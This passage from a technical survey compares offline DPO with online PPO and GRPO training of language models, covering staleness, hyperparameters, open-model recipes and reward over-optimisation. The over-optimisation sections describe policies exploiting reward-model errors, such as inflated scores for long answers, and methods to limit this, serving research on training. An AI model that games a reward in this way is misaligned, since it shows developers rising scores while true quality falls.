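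*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) introduced this loss and tested it on 16 video games with deliberately outdated data. Standard PPO did worse even when the data were only slightly old, while the decoupled version lost little until they were about eight iterations old. This may not hold for language models.

Li and colleagues instead discard surplus answers from the queue. Discarding the oldest would mostly remove long answers, which often belong to hard problems. When choosing what to discard, their method, PACE, therefore gives less weight to lag that built up while an answer was being written if the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text. On six mathematics benchmarks, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

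That measure is more useful than generation speed alone, because a faster system saves no time if it needs many more updates to reach the same quality. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found reported reductions in both the compute used per generation and the amount of generation the policy needed for only 12 of them.

In online training, even without any lag, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the policy can calculate different probabilities for the same token from the same weights. This distorts the ratio in the PPO and GRPO losses. Offline DPO avoids the problem because the training software calculates all the probabilities in the DPO loss.

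### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

DPO has fewer settings to choose than PPO or GRPO. The main ones are β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. PPO adds the clipping range, λ, the critic's learning rate and the number of updates per batch, while GRPO replaces the critic's settings with the group size. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* states that IPO and KTO are more stable and need less tuning than PPO-based methods.

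CroCo shows that offline DPO can work across models and languages without separate tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on each of seven languages separately and on all seven together, always with β = 0.1, the same learning rate and one pass through the data. In those 28 comparisons, DPO never lowered a model's average test score by more than 1.3 points, while supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered it by as much as 11.3.

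Online training can be more sensitive to its settings. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, refreshing the generator too rarely made training unstable even with the DPO loss, so switching from PPO or GRPO to DPO doesn't remove that risk.

But DPO's results depend heavily on β and on when training stops. Pipano and colleagues' DPO model, for example, got worse with further passes through the data. None of these experiments varied the settings of both families over comparable ranges on the same task, so they don't show which family is more sensitive overall. They do show that DPO's settings need care, even though it has fewer of them.

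### How online training exploits a reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward rises while true quality falls. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 equally good answers and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring answer will typically score about 1.6 above the average, entirely because of error. PPO and GRPO make such answers more likely. If the errors follow a pattern, such as overly high scores for long answers, the policy learns that pattern.

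*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of error. The policy may produce text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, which makes the reward model's scores unreliable. The reward model may also have learned to reward a feature that accompanied good answers in the data but didn't make them good. In earlier experiments, the KL penalty alone did not prevent over-optimisation.

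Those experiments, on standard RLHF, led to a formula for how true quality changes with distance from the reference. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is

gain = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at d = exp(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, so the KL divergence at which all the improvement has disappeared is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. If quality peaks at a KL divergence of 20, the formula predicts that the policy will be no better than the reference at about 148.

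### How DPO over-optimises without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in offline methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

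As the KL divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint usually did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula for RLHF fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

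Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a policy ranked pairs was clearly related to its win rate. A developer who watched only those two metrics could have trained well past the best point.

A learned reward is not a reliable sign of over-optimisation in online training either. But online training produces new answers, which developers can read or score with another reward model. With offline DPO, they have to stop at intervals to sample answers for evaluation.

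Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the problem seen earlier with the pair A and B, where many policies can minimise the same loss. Conflicting labels leave even more freedom. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally likely under the reference, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time then minimises DPO's loss. So does a policy that writes C almost every time, as long as A and B remain equally likely.

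Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's implicit KL constraint weakens during training. When the margin m is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The middle term pushes the margin up, and the squared term limits it. When the answers come from the current policy, minimising the average squared term changes the policy in the same direction as minimising its KL divergence from the reference. With a fixed dataset, this is true only near the start of training. As the policy changes, the squared term constrains only the probabilities of answers in the data, so probability can shift to other answers.

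Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the probability ratio π/π_ref of each of its two answers. If both answers have become half as likely as under the reference, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. A cap on the weight stops a few pairs from dominating. As the answers in the dataset become less likely, they affect training less and less, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

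The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. In the summarisation experiments at β = 0.01, most of the other methods did best after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO stayed level or kept improving, with a much lower KL divergence. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, GPT-4 preferred the IS-DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller, from 5.8% to 6.3%, and another regularised method, χPO, reached 6.9%.

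IS-DPO limits how far the policy drifts but, like other offline methods, has no scores for answers outside the dataset.

### Recipes for open models

Several developers of open models use both preference pairs and online reinforcement learning. The table gives the order of the stages after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Stages |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Offline DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
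| LFM2 | DPO on semi-online pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Apertus | QRPO |
| Apertus 1.5 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then DPO |
| OffSeeker | Offline DPO |

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* interprets Tülu 3's order as a division of labour, in which DPO first teaches the preferred tone and format and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass the checks. Apertus 1.5 uses the opposite order, so the field has no settled sequence.

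DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, relied mainly on GRPO with verifiable rewards. Gholipour and colleagues note that this reduced its developers' dependence on human-written reasoning examples. OffSeeker's developers avoided online training because of its cost.

### When offline pairs are enough

Training on offline pairs is reasonable when developers already have human comparisons but no reliable way to score new answers. They could train a reward model on those comparisons and use it online, but Sun and colleagues found that this can do worse than offline training. Collecting a small set of human judgements on the current policy's own answers would help them judge whether the reward model is accurate enough. Without that check, offline DPO with regular evaluation is safer.

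Offline pairs also suit a small budget because developers can reuse one dataset for many runs. Training only small added matrices, as in CroCo, removes most of the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state. PPO and GRPO can save memory this way too, but it doesn't speed up their generation.

Online training is more attractive when a program can check the answers, because the program can judge each new sample without a learned reward model. Checking an answer often takes little compute compared with writing it.

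Online training takes the most compute on long reasoning, where a fixed dataset is also least adequate. In He and colleagues' run, the average answer became ten times as long during training, so answers from the starting model would soon have looked very different from the policy's own. People would also struggle to compare two 10,000-token solutions, while a program can check the final answers.

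Semi-online DPO is a compromise for developers who have a good scorer but want a simpler system. It lets them run generation and training separately, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the longest answer before every update. They still need the same number of answers per update.
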